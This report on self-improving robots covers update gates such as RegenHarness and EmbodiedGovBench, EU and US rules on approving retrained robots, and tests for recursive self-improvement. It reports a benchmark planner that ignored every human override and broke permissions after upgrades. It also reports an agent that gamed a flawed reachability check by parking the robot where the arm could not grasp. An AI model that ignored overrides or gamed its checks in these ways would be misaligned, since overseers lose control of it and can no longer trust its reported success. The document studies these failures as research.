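Even a test on a real robot can give the wrong answer if it checks only the final position. In *RegenHarness* (Wang, Jie and colleagues, 2026), a four-legged robot walked a circuit, starting 0.23 m from the finish. The system counted anything within 0.40 m as an arrival, so a check of distance alone would have recorded success before the robot took a step. The actual check required the robot to leave, follow the route and return. The robot went as far as 6.2 m from the finish before coming back.

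RegenHarness separates a model's proposals from verified progress. The model may propose that the robot has finished a stage, and a controller may report that the robot has stopped moving, but neither can mark the stage as complete. A separate check compares the evidence with the stage's requirements. After the last stage, another check compares the result with the user's original request.

Wang and colleagues apply the same idea to changes in the harness itself. Records from earlier missions suggest a change, for example to how the robot recovers from a blocked path. The candidate $\tilde H_j$ then replaces the current version $H_j$ only if it passes:

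$$H_{j+1} = \begin{cases} \tilde H_j & \text{if } A(\tilde H_j, H_j, T_j) = 1 \\ H_j & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$T_j$ is a fixed set of tests. It includes normal tasks and faults such as out-of-date sensor readings, repeated commands and interrupted runs. The acceptance rule $A$ equals 1 only if the candidate:

- keeps the existing safety and evidence requirements
- does no worse on the designated tests
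- improves a measure that the developers chose beforehand
- has authorisation for release

The software that proposes changes can't weaken this rule. A new version of the robot's harness takes effect only between missions. If a release fails, the system returns to the last accepted version.

This release procedure covers much of what a gate needs, but it doesn't specify a trial on part of a fleet. It applies only to the harness, because the protocol excludes changes to a model's weights while the system is in use. Wang and colleagues demonstrate the robot carrying out inspections, but they report no measured cycle in which the system proposed, tested and released an improvement, so the procedure still needs an experiment.

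### RoboFoundry's replay tests

Liang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *RoboFoundry*, do report results from a system that keeps its own changes. The foundation model stays frozen while the system edits its memory and skills. A repair for one task has to work in a new attempt at that task. Before a repair can become a general rule, it faces a replay test:

1. The system finds stored records of successful repairs to the same kind of weakness in other tasks.
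2. It gives the revised system the situation as it was before each repair.
3. The revised system proposes its own repair.
4. The model, with its supporting system, scores that proposal against the repair that had worked.

The general rule passes if the average difference is not negative:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(r_i^{\text{proposed}} - r_i^{\text{recorded}}\right) \ge 0$$

Replay takes few resources and doesn't require moving a robot. But the proposed repairs don't run during this test, so a plausible repair that would fail in practice can still get a high score. The judge also uses the same model as the system that wrote the proposal, so it may miss the same problems.

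An average can also hide a loss. Suppose three recorded repairs score 0.8, 0.8 and 0.7, and the new proposals score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.8. The average difference is zero, so the rule passes even though it did worse in the second case. If that case concerned stopping near a person, the gains in the other two would not make up for it. RegenHarness's requirement that no designated test gets worse is better suited to safety.

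In a simulated benchmark with the model Qwen3.7-Plus, the full system, which also kept general rules, scored 11.2% higher in relative terms than a version that kept only task-specific repairs. This supports using the replay test to choose what to keep during development, which is much easier than approving a robot for work.

### EmbodiedGovBench

An update can also change what a robot is allowed to do. If the robot keeps following its old plan, it may then complete the task by breaking a rule. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a benchmark for such problems. Its seven categories are forbidden actions, changing conditions, recovery from failure, rules that must hold in new settings, upgrades, human override and complete records.

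Their experiment covered five of the categories, leaving out new settings and scoring records only within the other tests. They ran four simulated planners through 125 household scenarios, 25 of which included an upgrade in the middle of a task. The table compares a planner built only to finish tasks with the same planner plus checks on permissions, versions and human commands:

| | Task-only planner | With checks |
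|---|---|---|
| Upgrades detected | 40% | 100% |
| Permission violations after an upgrade | 50% | 0% |
| Task success in upgrade scenarios | 100% | 80% |
| Human overrides obeyed | 0% | 100% |
| Task success in override scenarios | 100% | 52% |

A pre-deployment test that measured only task success would select the planner that ignored every human override. Success on the right is probably lower partly because the robots obeyed overrides, since a robot can't finish a task after someone tells it to stop.

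The planner with checks detected every upgrade but scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adjusting its plan to the new permissions. Refusing to continue is safer than breaking a rule, but a robot that often stops after updates would not be very useful.

These results are more useful for showing how the tests work than for predicting how real products would behave, because the planners were simplified stand-ins and the extra checks matched what the benchmark measures. All four planners scored close to 1 for recovery, which Qin and colleagues attribute to scenarios that did not test recovery hard enough.

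### Which updates a humanoid should accept

Nguyen and colleagues propose a general scheme for humanoids that continue to change after delivery. An update is admissible if it passes four checks, with the cheaper ones first:

1. **Trust region:** the change is small enough to detect and reverse if it does harm.
2. **Verification:** the new version passes tests in a simulator or world model.
3. **Monotonicity:** no skill on a protected list of safety-critical skills gets worse.
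4. **Alignment:** the robot's goals still match what its operator and users want.

All of this happens inside a "human envelope", which means people can pause the updates, restore an earlier version, and lock parts such as a proven walking controller. They can still do this after the robot has accepted an update.

The permitted size of a change depends on how uncertain the predictions are. For example, after a robot gets a new gripper, the predictions about grasping from a world model trained with the old one will be uncertain. The scheme would allow only a small correction at first, then larger ones as the robot gathers experience with the new gripper.

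The survey identifies two gaps in existing safeguards. One is that no humanoid system it covers explicitly protects safety-critical skills from getting worse. A humanoid that learns to carry bigger boxes might become slower to stop, and a higher average score could conceal this. The requirement is simple to write:

$$a_k(\text{new}) \ge a_k(\text{old}) \quad \text{for every protected skill } k$$

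Here $a_k$ is the robot's ability at skill $k$. The rule is hard to enforce because tests only estimate ability. Even if an update harms none of ten protected skills, at least one measured score will almost certainly fall by chance. The gate therefore has to allow some drop in measured scores, and the size of that margin determines how much real decline could go undetected.

Tests can also miss changes in the robot's body. If a knee wears or an arm bends, the simulator may test the update on a body model that no longer matches the robot. This mismatch can affect every later check. A practical response would be to recalibrate the robot before testing an update, and to repeat the safety tests after a repair even if the software has not changed.

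Nguyen and colleagues also want to track safety over a robot's lifetime, using a safety-regression rate: the share of update steps at which the robot falls outside its permitted limits. Violations at two of 40 steps would give a rate of 5%. The rate does not distinguish minor violations from serious ones, so a useful report would also describe each one.

### Who gives permission

RegenHarness requires authorisation for each release, but Wang and colleagues do not specify who gives it. The authoriser could be an engineer, a safety manager or the customer whose building the robot patrols. The choice matters because the first author and several colleagues work at Country Garden Services, a company that could use such a robot itself.

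The accounts of RECAP, the AGIBOT fleet and Unitree Rehearsal do not include whether a new version is tested before it is deployed. Any of the companies may have an internal testing procedure that it had no reason to describe in its research papers and speeches.

A customer would benefit from knowing the job title of the person who approves an update, which test results that person sees, and whether that person can withdraw the update once robots are using it.

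## Who must approve a changed robot under the law

For most robots in the EU, the manufacturer will approve updates itself. New machinery rules apply from 20 January 2027, and they require an outside check of robots mainly when learned software protects people. A robot that learns to fold shirts better needs no outside approval, however much its weights have changed. Who must approve a change depends on whether it affects safety, whether the manufacturer planned for it, and who made it.

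### The EU's machinery rules

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* replaces a directive from 2006 and covers most robots sold for work. It excludes machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so many experimental robots are exempt. Before selling a robot, the manufacturer must assess its risks, show that it meets the health and safety requirements, sign a declaration and attach the CE marking. A company that builds robots for its own use must do the same before using them.

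A later change is a "substantial modification" only if it meets four conditions:

1. It takes place after the robot is on the market or in service, by physical or digital means.
2. The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
3. It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
4. It requires new guards or protective devices that involve altering the safety control system, or extra measures to keep the robot stable or strong enough.

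Retraining is a digital change, so it can qualify, but many retrained policies would not meet the fourth condition. If a policy learns to move parcels faster and the existing safety controller still slows the arm near people, the robot may not need new protection. A retrained walking controller is more likely to qualify, because if retraining makes a humanoid fall more often, the robot may need extra stability measures.

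Anyone who carries out a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties and must have the affected machine assessed again. Private users who modify their robots for their own use are exempt. The threshold is lower for importers and distributors, who take on these duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

These duties fall on people and companies, but the regulation doesn't specify who carried out the modification when a robot retrains itself. If a robot updates its weights overnight at a customer's site, it could be the company that designed the retraining loop or the one that switched it on. A contract between them could divide the work and the costs, but it would not determine who is legally the manufacturer.

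#### Planning for learned changes

The second condition gives manufacturers a good reason to plan for learning, because a planned change is not a substantial modification. But the plan has to be part of the original risk assessment, and a line in the manual saying that the robot "may learn" would probably not be enough. According to the regulation's recitals, the assessment should cover software updates that the manufacturer foresees when it sells the machine. It must also cover foreseeable hazards from the intended evolution of the robot's behaviour.

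Some changes are not allowed even if they were planned. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may alter settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, explicitly including during the robot's learning phase. A robot with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe.

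The robot has to identify the software it needs to operate safely and collect evidence of changes to its software. The log of safety software versions must cover the five years after each upload. For software-based safety systems in self-evolving machines, data on safety-related decisions must remain available for one year. These records would help an inspector find out which version was running at the time of an accident, but they don't show that anyone tested that version properly.

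### When an outside body must assess the software

For most machinery, the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself. But a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products, must assess systems "with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". This applies both to safety components sold separately and to systems built into a machine. For a built-in system, the notified body assesses only that system, not the rest of the robot.

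A safety function is one that serves a protective measure and whose failure could increase a risk. Stopping the arm when a person comes near is an obvious example. The manufacturer of a self-evolving safety system can choose among three procedures:

- **Type examination:** the notified body examines the design and a sample, and the manufacturer then makes sure that production matches them.
- **Full quality assurance:** the notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's system for design, production and testing.
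- **Unit verification:** the notified body assesses an individual machine.

For a robot that changes often, full quality assurance is probably more practical than type examination, because the notified body supervises the manufacturer's process and doesn't examine each design in the same way. A type-examination certificate lasts at most five years, and the manufacturer must tell the notified body about any modification to the approved type that may affect its compliance and get additional approval for it.

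The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a neural network that learned from data at the factory but has fixed weights when the customer receives it. Many safety systems use such a network. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance blog, argues that these networks should count as self-evolving, because their complexity and unpredictable behaviour come from learning even if the learning has stopped.

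The recitals give some support to both sides. They justify outside assessment partly on the grounds that these systems depend on data and are opaque, which is also true of a network with fixed weights. But they also exclude software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and only executes programmed functions. A network with fixed weights fits the description of software that cannot learn or evolve, but it fits badly with the description of software that only executes programmed functions.

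The meaning of "self-evolving behaviour" can decide whether anyone outside the company checks the product. A separately sold device for detecting people, without such behaviour, belongs to a less strict category. Its manufacturer can assess it alone if it follows harmonised standards (European technical standards recognised under the law) that cover all the relevant requirements. Until the authorities or courts settle what the term means, a manufacturer of a learned person detector would be wise to ask a notified body before selling it.

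### The AI Act and the 2026 Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's 2024 general law on artificial intelligence, has a clearer rule for systems that continue to learn. A high-risk system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification. *Article 43.4*, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, exempts a learned change if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

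Under the AI Act's *Recital 128*, a change that may affect compliance, such as a new software architecture, should lead to a new assessment, and so should a new intended purpose. This trigger is broader than the one for machinery, which is met only if the change also makes new protective measures necessary. Under the Act, a provider could specify that a robot's network may retrain on new parcel images, within stated limits and subject to stated tests. Replacing the network with a different architecture would fall outside that plan.

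However, this rule no longer applies directly to machinery. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved machinery to a part of the AI Act's product list where only a few of the act's articles apply. Article 43, which contains the exemption for changes fixed in advance, is not one of them. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a manufacturer should therefore, in principle, need no separate assessment under the AI Act.

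The Omnibus also delayed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems. These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as some in employment, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of the product they belong to. By the later date, the European Commission must have added equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules. That leaves more than 18 months in which the new machinery regulation applies without them.

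The European Union lists the parts of the AI Act that the additions must reflect, and Article 43 is missing from this list too. The omission may matter less than it seems, because the machinery regulation already excludes planned changes from its definition of substantial modification. The list does include Article 17, on quality management, which requires procedures for managing modifications. Still, no machinery rule specifies how precisely manufacturers must describe a change that a robot will learn later.

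### A warehouse robot under the EU rules

Suppose that in March 2027 a warehouse buys a mobile robot with an arm. One neural network chooses how to grasp parcels. Another uses cameras to detect people and slows or stops the robot when someone comes close. After six months, engineers retrain both networks on recordings from the warehouse.

#### The grasping policy

The manufacturer planned for new grasping policies and set limits on speed, force, parcel weight and reach. A separate safety controller enforces these limits, and the grasping policy cannot change them. If the manufacturer's retrained policy stays within them, it is a planned change, so it isn't a substantial modification. The manufacturer checks that its risk assessment still holds and updates its documents. No notified body has to approve the policy, even if retraining changed every model weight.

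The warehouse company could also retrain the policy itself, for parcels heavier than the manufacturer allowed. The robot might then tip over when it holds a heavy parcel with its arm fully extended, unless someone fits stabilisers. The manufacturer didn't plan this change, and it increases a risk and requires extra measures for stability, so it meets all four conditions for a substantial modification. The warehouse company becomes the manufacturer in law, but it can usually carry out the new assessment itself, without an outside check, because grasping parcels is not a safety function.

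Under the AI Act's revised definitions, software used only for efficiency or automation is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. A grasping policy that can drop a 30 kg parcel on someone's foot might therefore count as a safety component. That alone would not make it high-risk, because the product must also require a third-party assessment. Manufacturers will have to watch how the Commission handles such cases in its additions to the machinery rules.

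#### The function that detects people

Retraining the person detector is different, because its failure could directly cause an injury. If the detector counts as self-evolving and a notified body examined it before the sale, the manufacturer must tell that body about a retrained version that may affect compliance and get its additional approval. This applies even if the new version is better on average, because it could still be worse at noticing a worker who kneels to pick up a fallen parcel.

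The law is less clear if the warehouse retrains the detector without the manufacturer's involvement. If the change requires new protective devices and an altered safety control system, it is a substantial modification, and the warehouse must go to a notified body. But if the new version is worse and the obvious fix is to reinstall the old one, the fourth condition, read literally, might not be met. The warehouse would still have made the robot more dangerous, and its duties to protect its workers would still apply. A well-designed robot should prevent this by blocking unauthorised changes to its safety software.

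| Change | Likely legal status | Who assesses it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer retrains grasping within planned limits | Planned change | Manufacturer |
| Warehouse retrains grasping for heavier parcels, and the robot needs stabilisers | Substantial modification | Warehouse, as the new manufacturer |
| Manufacturer retrains the approved person detector | Modification of the approved type | Notified body |
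| Warehouse retrains the person detector, and the robot needs new protection built into its safety controls | Substantial modification | Notified body, at the warehouse's request |

### Approving the plan in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed way to handle learned changes in medical devices. Under a power that Congress gave it in 2022, it can approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without a new application for each one. The FDA's 2024 guidance on AI devices asks for three parts:

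1. **Description of modifications:** the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
2. **Modification protocol:** how it will collect data, retrain the software, test it and release the update, including the results the new version must achieve.
3. **Impact assessment:** the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the protocol controls those risks.

For example, a plan for a surgical camera robot might allow retraining on videos from more hospitals, so that the camera follows the surgeon's instruments better. The plan would set the test and the minimum accuracy beforehand. If a retrained version failed the test, the manufacturer could not release it under the plan. A new use, such as letting the robot cut tissue, would need a separate application.

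At least one surgical robot appears to have such a plan. Moon Surgical announced in 2025 that the FDA had cleared one for Maestro, which holds the camera and instruments for a surgeon during keyhole operations. This is a useful but narrow precedent, because the plan covers specified changes by the manufacturer and doesn't allow the robot to learn freely from each operation.

Vehicle law focuses more on the organisation that sends the updates. UN Regulation 156, which applies to road vehicles in the EU and many other places, requires manufacturers to have a certified system for managing software updates. The certificate lasts up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects a characteristic that the authorities approved, such as braking. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extended or new approval before releasing the update.

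Regulation 156 also requires manufacturers to track the software relevant to each approval and to ensure that a failed wireless update leaves the vehicle safe. The regulation does not cover warehouse robots, but the same approach applied to a robot fleet would require AGIBOT, for example, to classify each new set of weights before sending it out. That would be hard to combine with an automatic release every 50 training steps, unless the authority had accepted the release procedure and its limits in advance.

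### Robot standards, and workplaces in the US and China

ISO 10218:2025, the international safety standard for industrial robots, has one part for robot manufacturers and another for the companies that install robots in workplaces. It sets requirements for safety functions and relies heavily on risk assessment. It does not appear to have a separate approval procedure for learned policies, so if a retrained policy changes the robot's paths, speed or loads, the people responsible for the installation should check whether their risk assessment still applies.

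ISO 25785-1, a standard in preparation, covers industrial robots that must actively keep their balance, such as humanoids. The usual way to make a robot arm safe is to cut its power, but a humanoid without power may fall on someone. The standard's published title and scope concern stability, not learning, so it is too early to expect rules on how often a company may retrain a walking controller.

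In the US, no federal agency approves ordinary industrial robots before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has no standard specifically for robots, but employers must still protect workers from recognised serious hazards and follow general rules, such as those on machine guards. The American version of ISO 10218 is voluntary, although OSHA can use such standards as evidence that a hazard was well known. Retraining a robot does not require official approval, but an employer can face a penalty if the retrained robot endangers workers.

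China also places much of the responsibility on employers. Its Work Safety Law requires safety equipment to meet national or industry standards, and some Chinese robot standards follow earlier versions of ISO 10218. Manufacturers can seek voluntary robot certification. None of these appears to require new official approval each time a workplace robot learns, though Chinese authorities are developing more standards for humanoids.

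## How to tell whether a loop is recursive

The EU's machinery rules depend on the term "self-evolving" but don't define it. Researchers, by contrast, define "recursive" in at least three ways, and the same robot can be recursive under one definition but not under another.

### Three definitions

The broadest definition covers any process in which improving a system helps improve it further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) calls a process recursive if the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for more. The cycle can involve AI agents, people, automatic tests and computers together, and no program has to rewrite itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also models a whole research system, in which better AI makes research more productive. The argument for this definition is that it tracks what matters most in practice, whether progress leads to more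 progress. If engineers and AI agents together develop each generation of robots faster than the last, development is accelerating whether people or AI wrote the code.

The drawback is that the definition can cover almost any learning robot. As QT-Opt's arms got better at grasping, they collected more successful grasps for the next round of training, although the training method never changed. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (2015) excludes systems that get better without getting better at improving themselves. Its example is a compiler, a program that translates and optimises code, run on its own code. The first pass might make the compiler 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and the gains stop after a few more passes.

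A narrower definition, which Han and colleagues call "mechanistic" recursive self-improvement, requires the system to change how it collects, scores or learns from experience, then keep the change and use it in later learning. An outsider can check this from version records. The change doesn't have to help, whereas an older definition by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky required self-improvement to expand the system's capacity to improve, according to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026). A new sampling rule that slows learning would meet Han and colleagues' definition but not Yudkowsky's.

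The most demanding definition requires AI systems to design their own successors with little or no human help. The idea goes back to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses the term "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for a slightly weaker version, in which AI systems do much of the work of producing, testing and installing successive improvements with limited human direction. They may still depend on human infrastructure. The argument for this definition is that it marks the point where people no longer set the pace of improvement and can't easily slow it.

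The condition is even stricter for Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine, a theoretical agent that may rewrite any part of its code, but only after proving that the change is beneficial. A robot could hardly meet that condition, because a proof about grasping would have to cover friction, worn motors and objects that nobody has measured.

A human-bounded loop can meet the first two definitions. It cannot meet the third in its fully autonomous form.

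### Four levels of evidence

Han and colleagues grade the evidence for a claim on a scale from L0 to L3. The examples use Krishnan's grasping robot and are hypothetical:

| Level | What a study must show | Example |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The robot adapts during an attempt, and the change disappears at the reset | It tries a second grip after a slip |
| L1 | A retained change helps in later, independent attempts | Training on failed grasps raises success on new objects |
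| L2 | The system revises part of its improver, and later updates use the revision | It raises the share of repeated failures from 10% to 20% and keeps that share |
| L3 | The revised improver produces larger gains than the old one under equal conditions | Policies trained with the 20% share improve more from the same start |

A level applies to one version of a system in one test, and it does not measure how much human help the system needs. A simulated robot that practises for weeks without help may reach only L1, while a robot supported by a large team could in principle reach L3.

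### Comparing the old and new improvers

To test for L3, researchers make two copies of the same learner. The old improver works on one copy and the new improver on the other, with equal resources. The gain from an improver $\varphi$ is

$$G(\varphi; x_0, B, \mathcal{T}) = J_{\mathcal{T}}\big(U_\varphi^B(x_0)\big) - J_{\mathcal{T}}(x_0)$$

Here $x_0$ is the starting learner, $B$ is the set of resource limits, and $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of tasks kept out of training. $J_{\mathcal{T}}$ is the score on those tasks, and $U_\varphi^B(x_0)$ is the learner that the improver produces within the limits. If $\varphi'$ is the new improver, the difference between the gains is

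$$\Delta G = \mathbb{E}\big[G(\varphi'; x_0, B, \mathcal{T}) - G(\varphi; x_0, B, \mathcal{T})\big]$$

The $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over starting learners, groups of tasks and repeated runs. Two invented cases show how it works:

| Success (%) | Start | After old improver | After new improver | $\Delta G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 40 | 60 | 70 | 30 − 20 = 10 points |
| Case 2 | 40 | 25 | 35 | −5 − (−15) = 10 points |

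In case 2, both improvers make the robot worse. This could happen if both training programs cause forgetting but the new one causes less. Han and colleagues therefore also require a positive gain from the new improver before calling the recursion beneficial.

The old and new improvers need to be compared from the same starting point because a robot's progress over time can make the new one look better or worse than it is. Suppose the old improver takes a robot from 40% to 60%, and its replacement then takes the same robot from 60% to 75%. The gain falls from 20 points to 15, but the replacement may still be better, since the old improver had already fixed the easy failures.

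Han and colleagues propose two versions of the test. In one, both improvers receive the same recordings, which shows how well each uses experience. In the other, each collects its own experience within the same limits. The first version can reveal a better training algorithm, but the second is needed to reveal a better way of choosing practice tasks.

They also suggest testing a frozen learner alongside the others. If its score rises by 5 points, the robot or the measurements have drifted. Version records are necessary too, because an engineer could write a better training program by hand, which would give a positive $\Delta G$ without any recursion.

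The test is expensive on real robots. Suppose gains vary between runs with a standard deviation of 8 points. Detecting a $\Delta G$ of 10 points, with the error rates used earlier for comparing two versions of a policy, takes about

$$\frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2 \times 8^2}{10^2} \approx 10$$

complete improvement runs for each improver. At five robot-hours per run, that is 100 hours before any of the final tests.

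### One system for each component

Applying the criteria to published experiments gives these levels:

| Component | System | What later rounds inherit | Level supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | EmbodiRSI | A policy trained on data aimed at its weaknesses | L1 |
| Reward | Eureka | Reward code | L2 |
| Curriculum | FIND, the arm that chooses its tasks | A correction network and a critic | L1 |
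| Weights | RECAP | Recordings for retraining the policy | L1 |
| Code | ASPIRE | Robot skills and advice on finding faults | L1 for the skills, L2 for the advice |
| Body | Auto-Robotist | Rules for designing bodies | L2 |

FIND's arm stays at L1 even though its practice changes constantly, because the formula that chooses the tasks never changes.

Eureka comes closer to L3 than it may seem. Each reward function trains a new policy under the same settings, so an early reward and a later one can start under equal conditions. But the fitness function that selected the best reward also scored the result, so the test was not independent. Auto-Robotist lacks a comparison between GPT-5.5 with its library of design rules and GPT-5.5 with an empty library.

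A system's name or leaderboard rank can't establish L3. PhysicalRSI 1.0, which revises the harness around a frozen model, had the highest success rate on the simulated benchmark RoboDojo in a leaderboard snapshot from 28 September 2026 that Han and colleagues reproduce. It scored 31.4%, compared with 28.0% for a VLA called Simate-beta. Those scores measure how well the finished systems do tasks, not whether PhysicalRSI's revisions made it better at learning. RegenHarness's developers have proposed a controlled test of a revised improver, but a proposal without results doesn't establish L3 either.

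### When the coding model never changes

ENPIRE and RoboEvo² are the hardest to classify. ENPIRE's revised training programs govern later training runs, which fits L2. But the language model that writes them is external and stays the same, so a sceptic could reasonably call this a fixed improver that keeps producing new training programs.

Han and colleagues' definition allows for this, as it does for rewritten reward code. The objection still identifies a limit on growth. A program that trains a better pin-insertion policy does not make GPT-5.5 a better programmer. It can help with the next revision only by giving the model better code or notes to work from.

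RoboEvo² has a stronger connection between rounds, because its coding agent can draw on both earlier repairs and the improved policy. The experiment by Liu and colleagues with a frozen harness shows how the effect develops:

| Success of the policy alone (%) | Harness frozen | Harness revised | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 11.0 | 11.0 | 0 |
| Round 1 | 22.3 | 32.1 | 9.8 |
| Round 2 | 28.5 | 42.8 | 14.3 |
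| Round 3 | 33.6 | 52.3 | 18.7 |

This is the closest of the robot results here to a comparison of improvers. Both versions start from the same policy, and the widening gap suggests that the revised harness supplies increasingly useful training data. But the harness kept changing during the experiment, so the table compares continued revision with no revision, while L3 requires a comparison between two finished improvers.

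The falling cost of the coding agent is weaker evidence. The agent cost 77% less in the last round than in the first, probably because it had fewer failures to repair. Tests at the start of those two rounds showed that the policy's failure rate had fallen by 81%, from 89.0% to 17.1%.

Researchers could respond to the sceptic with an experiment that keeps the coding model the same. They would freeze the original harness and the one from round 8, and give each to GPT-6 Astra with the original policy and the same budget. The tasks would have to be new, because the later harness already contains solutions to the old ones. If the later harness still led to larger gains, they would have to come from what the loop had accumulated, which would be evidence for L3.

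It would not satisfy the most demanding definition, which requires the robots' experience to help train a new coding model that writes better revisions, with little human direction. A loop that chooses its own goals depends less on people, but doesn't become better at learning as a result. RoboEvo², for example, proposes its own practice tasks in simulation, where its policy alone reached 57.0% success on 40 tasks.

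### Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a software system from 2025, lets a coding agent rewrite its own code. The agent that proposes the next change can therefore be a product of earlier changes, although the system does not change the weights of the underlying language model. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes how the system keeps an archive of modified agents and selects among them by measured performance. The system uses tests instead of the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel Machine requires.

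A higher score on programming tasks shows that a modified agent is a better programmer. To show that inherited changes also make it better at producing further improvements, researchers need to remove the inheritance, for example by having the original agent write every modification, and see whether progress slows. Han and colleagues point to the Darwin Gödel Machine's ablations, which remove or freeze one part of the system, as a model for robotics.

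Software has an advantage here because its benchmarks are easy to repeat and because programming skill, unlike grasping skill, is also useful for editing an agent.

### A robot loop that stalled for 123 rounds

Wang, at the National University of Singapore, tested whether coding agents could improve a simulated household robot in a similar way. One agent studied the robot's failures and edited its skills. Another found and installed outside models on request. A change went live only if it fixed the recorded failure and then outperformed the old version in new scenes, including some from a task the first agent never saw. People could repair the testing software, which included the success checks and the agents' memory, but could not write robot code.

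The main task, which takes about 15 steps, was to put mustard and mayonnaise on the top shelf of a fridge. The loop ran for 123 rounds over several weeks, first with GPT-5.6 Sol and later with GPT-6 Astra. The robot never completed this task or a simpler one with a cabinet, and most of its successes at putting an object in a sink were accidental drops.

The agents did make one impressive discovery. The condiments started out of view, and no instruction mentioned this. Once people had corrected the success check to report that the target wasn't visible, an agent requested a model for choosing viewpoints, found a bug in it and built a skill for looking around. By round 16, the robot was searching for objects it couldn't see.

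Wang argues that an improvement adds to overall progress only if the agent is told the true cause of the failure, a fix is among the changes it can make, and the test can detect the benefit.

Finding the top shelf illustrates the second condition. The robot's vision models could find shelves but couldn't tell which one was on top. The agent tried to compensate by adding geometric rules, until the skill had 33 adjustable thresholds in about 3,000 lines of code. Qwen2.5-VL, a small model that reads images and text, found the right shelf in all four recorded views that Wang tried. The agents later installed models of this type, but the robot's code never called them.

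The third condition is difficult to meet in long tasks. If a change raises the success of step $j$ by $\Delta p_j$, the success of the whole task rises by

$$\Delta S = \pi_j\,\Delta p_j \prod_{i>j} p_i$$

Here $\pi_j$ is the chance of reaching step $j$, and the product is the chance of completing every later step. Suppose the robot reaches the grasp in 5% of attempts and completes the remaining steps 10% of the time after a good grasp. Raising grasping success from 40% to 80% increases overall success by only 0.05 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.002, or 0.2 percentage points. In a test of 100 attempts, the robot would reach the grasp only about five times. Evidence and repairs are therefore concentrated in the first steps, as they were in Wang's experiment.

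Errors in the testing software also affected what the agents learned. One check counted a target as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the arm. The agent learned to park the robot so that the target was almost exactly at the sphere's edge, where the arm could not reach it to grasp it.

People made 113 repairs to the testing software, about twice as many as the skill changes the loop accepted. Wang describes the loop as "recursive in the wrong place", because the agents improved the robot but only people improved the procedure that judged it. When agents refused to change a skill, some of their explanations correctly identified faults in that procedure. A more recursive version could let agents propose repairs to the procedure, then check each proposal against recorded decisions.

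This was one run in one simulated kitchen, without a control. The models and the testing software changed during the run, so the experiment can't show how much each problem contributed. Wang concludes that the agent was rarely the bottleneck, which fits the records well, but acknowledges that a different agent might have solved the task. Han and colleagues treat the result as evidence about how such loops fail, not as a refutation of recursive self-improvement.

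### Robot hours, wear and fabrication

Wang's rounds took one to three hours each even in simulation, and longer when an agent had to find a new model. Real robots add delays that a faster computer cannot remove. *ENPIRE* identifies access to robots, not computing, as the limiting resource.

Wear makes repeated experiments more expensive and harder to compare. Han and colleagues point out that returning an arm to its starting position doesn't restore a damaged object or cool a warm motor. Fabrication also delays loops that change the body, as it did RoboBuilder's.

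Better coding models could loosen these limits in two ways. The simpler one is to work faster. For example, if each round took four hours of agent work and six hours of robot time, an agent that worked instantly would cut the round from ten hours to six, so the loop could run at most 1.7 times as fast.

The second way, needing fewer experiments, has more potential. If a better model chose its experiments well enough to need only half as many, robot time would fall to three hours. Claude Opus 5.5's corrections to RoboBuilder's simulator are some evidence for this. But a model's skill at programming does not transfer automatically to hardware, as ENPIRE's failures on the real Push-T task showed.

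Checking an improvement also takes robot time, however good the model that proposed it. By the earlier formula for comparing success rates, reliably detecting a rise from 50% to 90% takes about 20 trials per version, compared with 325 for a rise from 92% to 97%. A better model can reduce the robot time needed by finding larger improvements, but a robot that already succeeds 92% of the time has little room for them.

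*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* includes in its model of AI research both the delay before an improvement raises research productivity and the growing difficulty of further progress. Robot trials lengthen the delay, and late progress is even slower because measuring improvement at high success rates takes more trials. Better coding models will therefore probably speed up the early development of a robot skill more than the final work of making it reliable.
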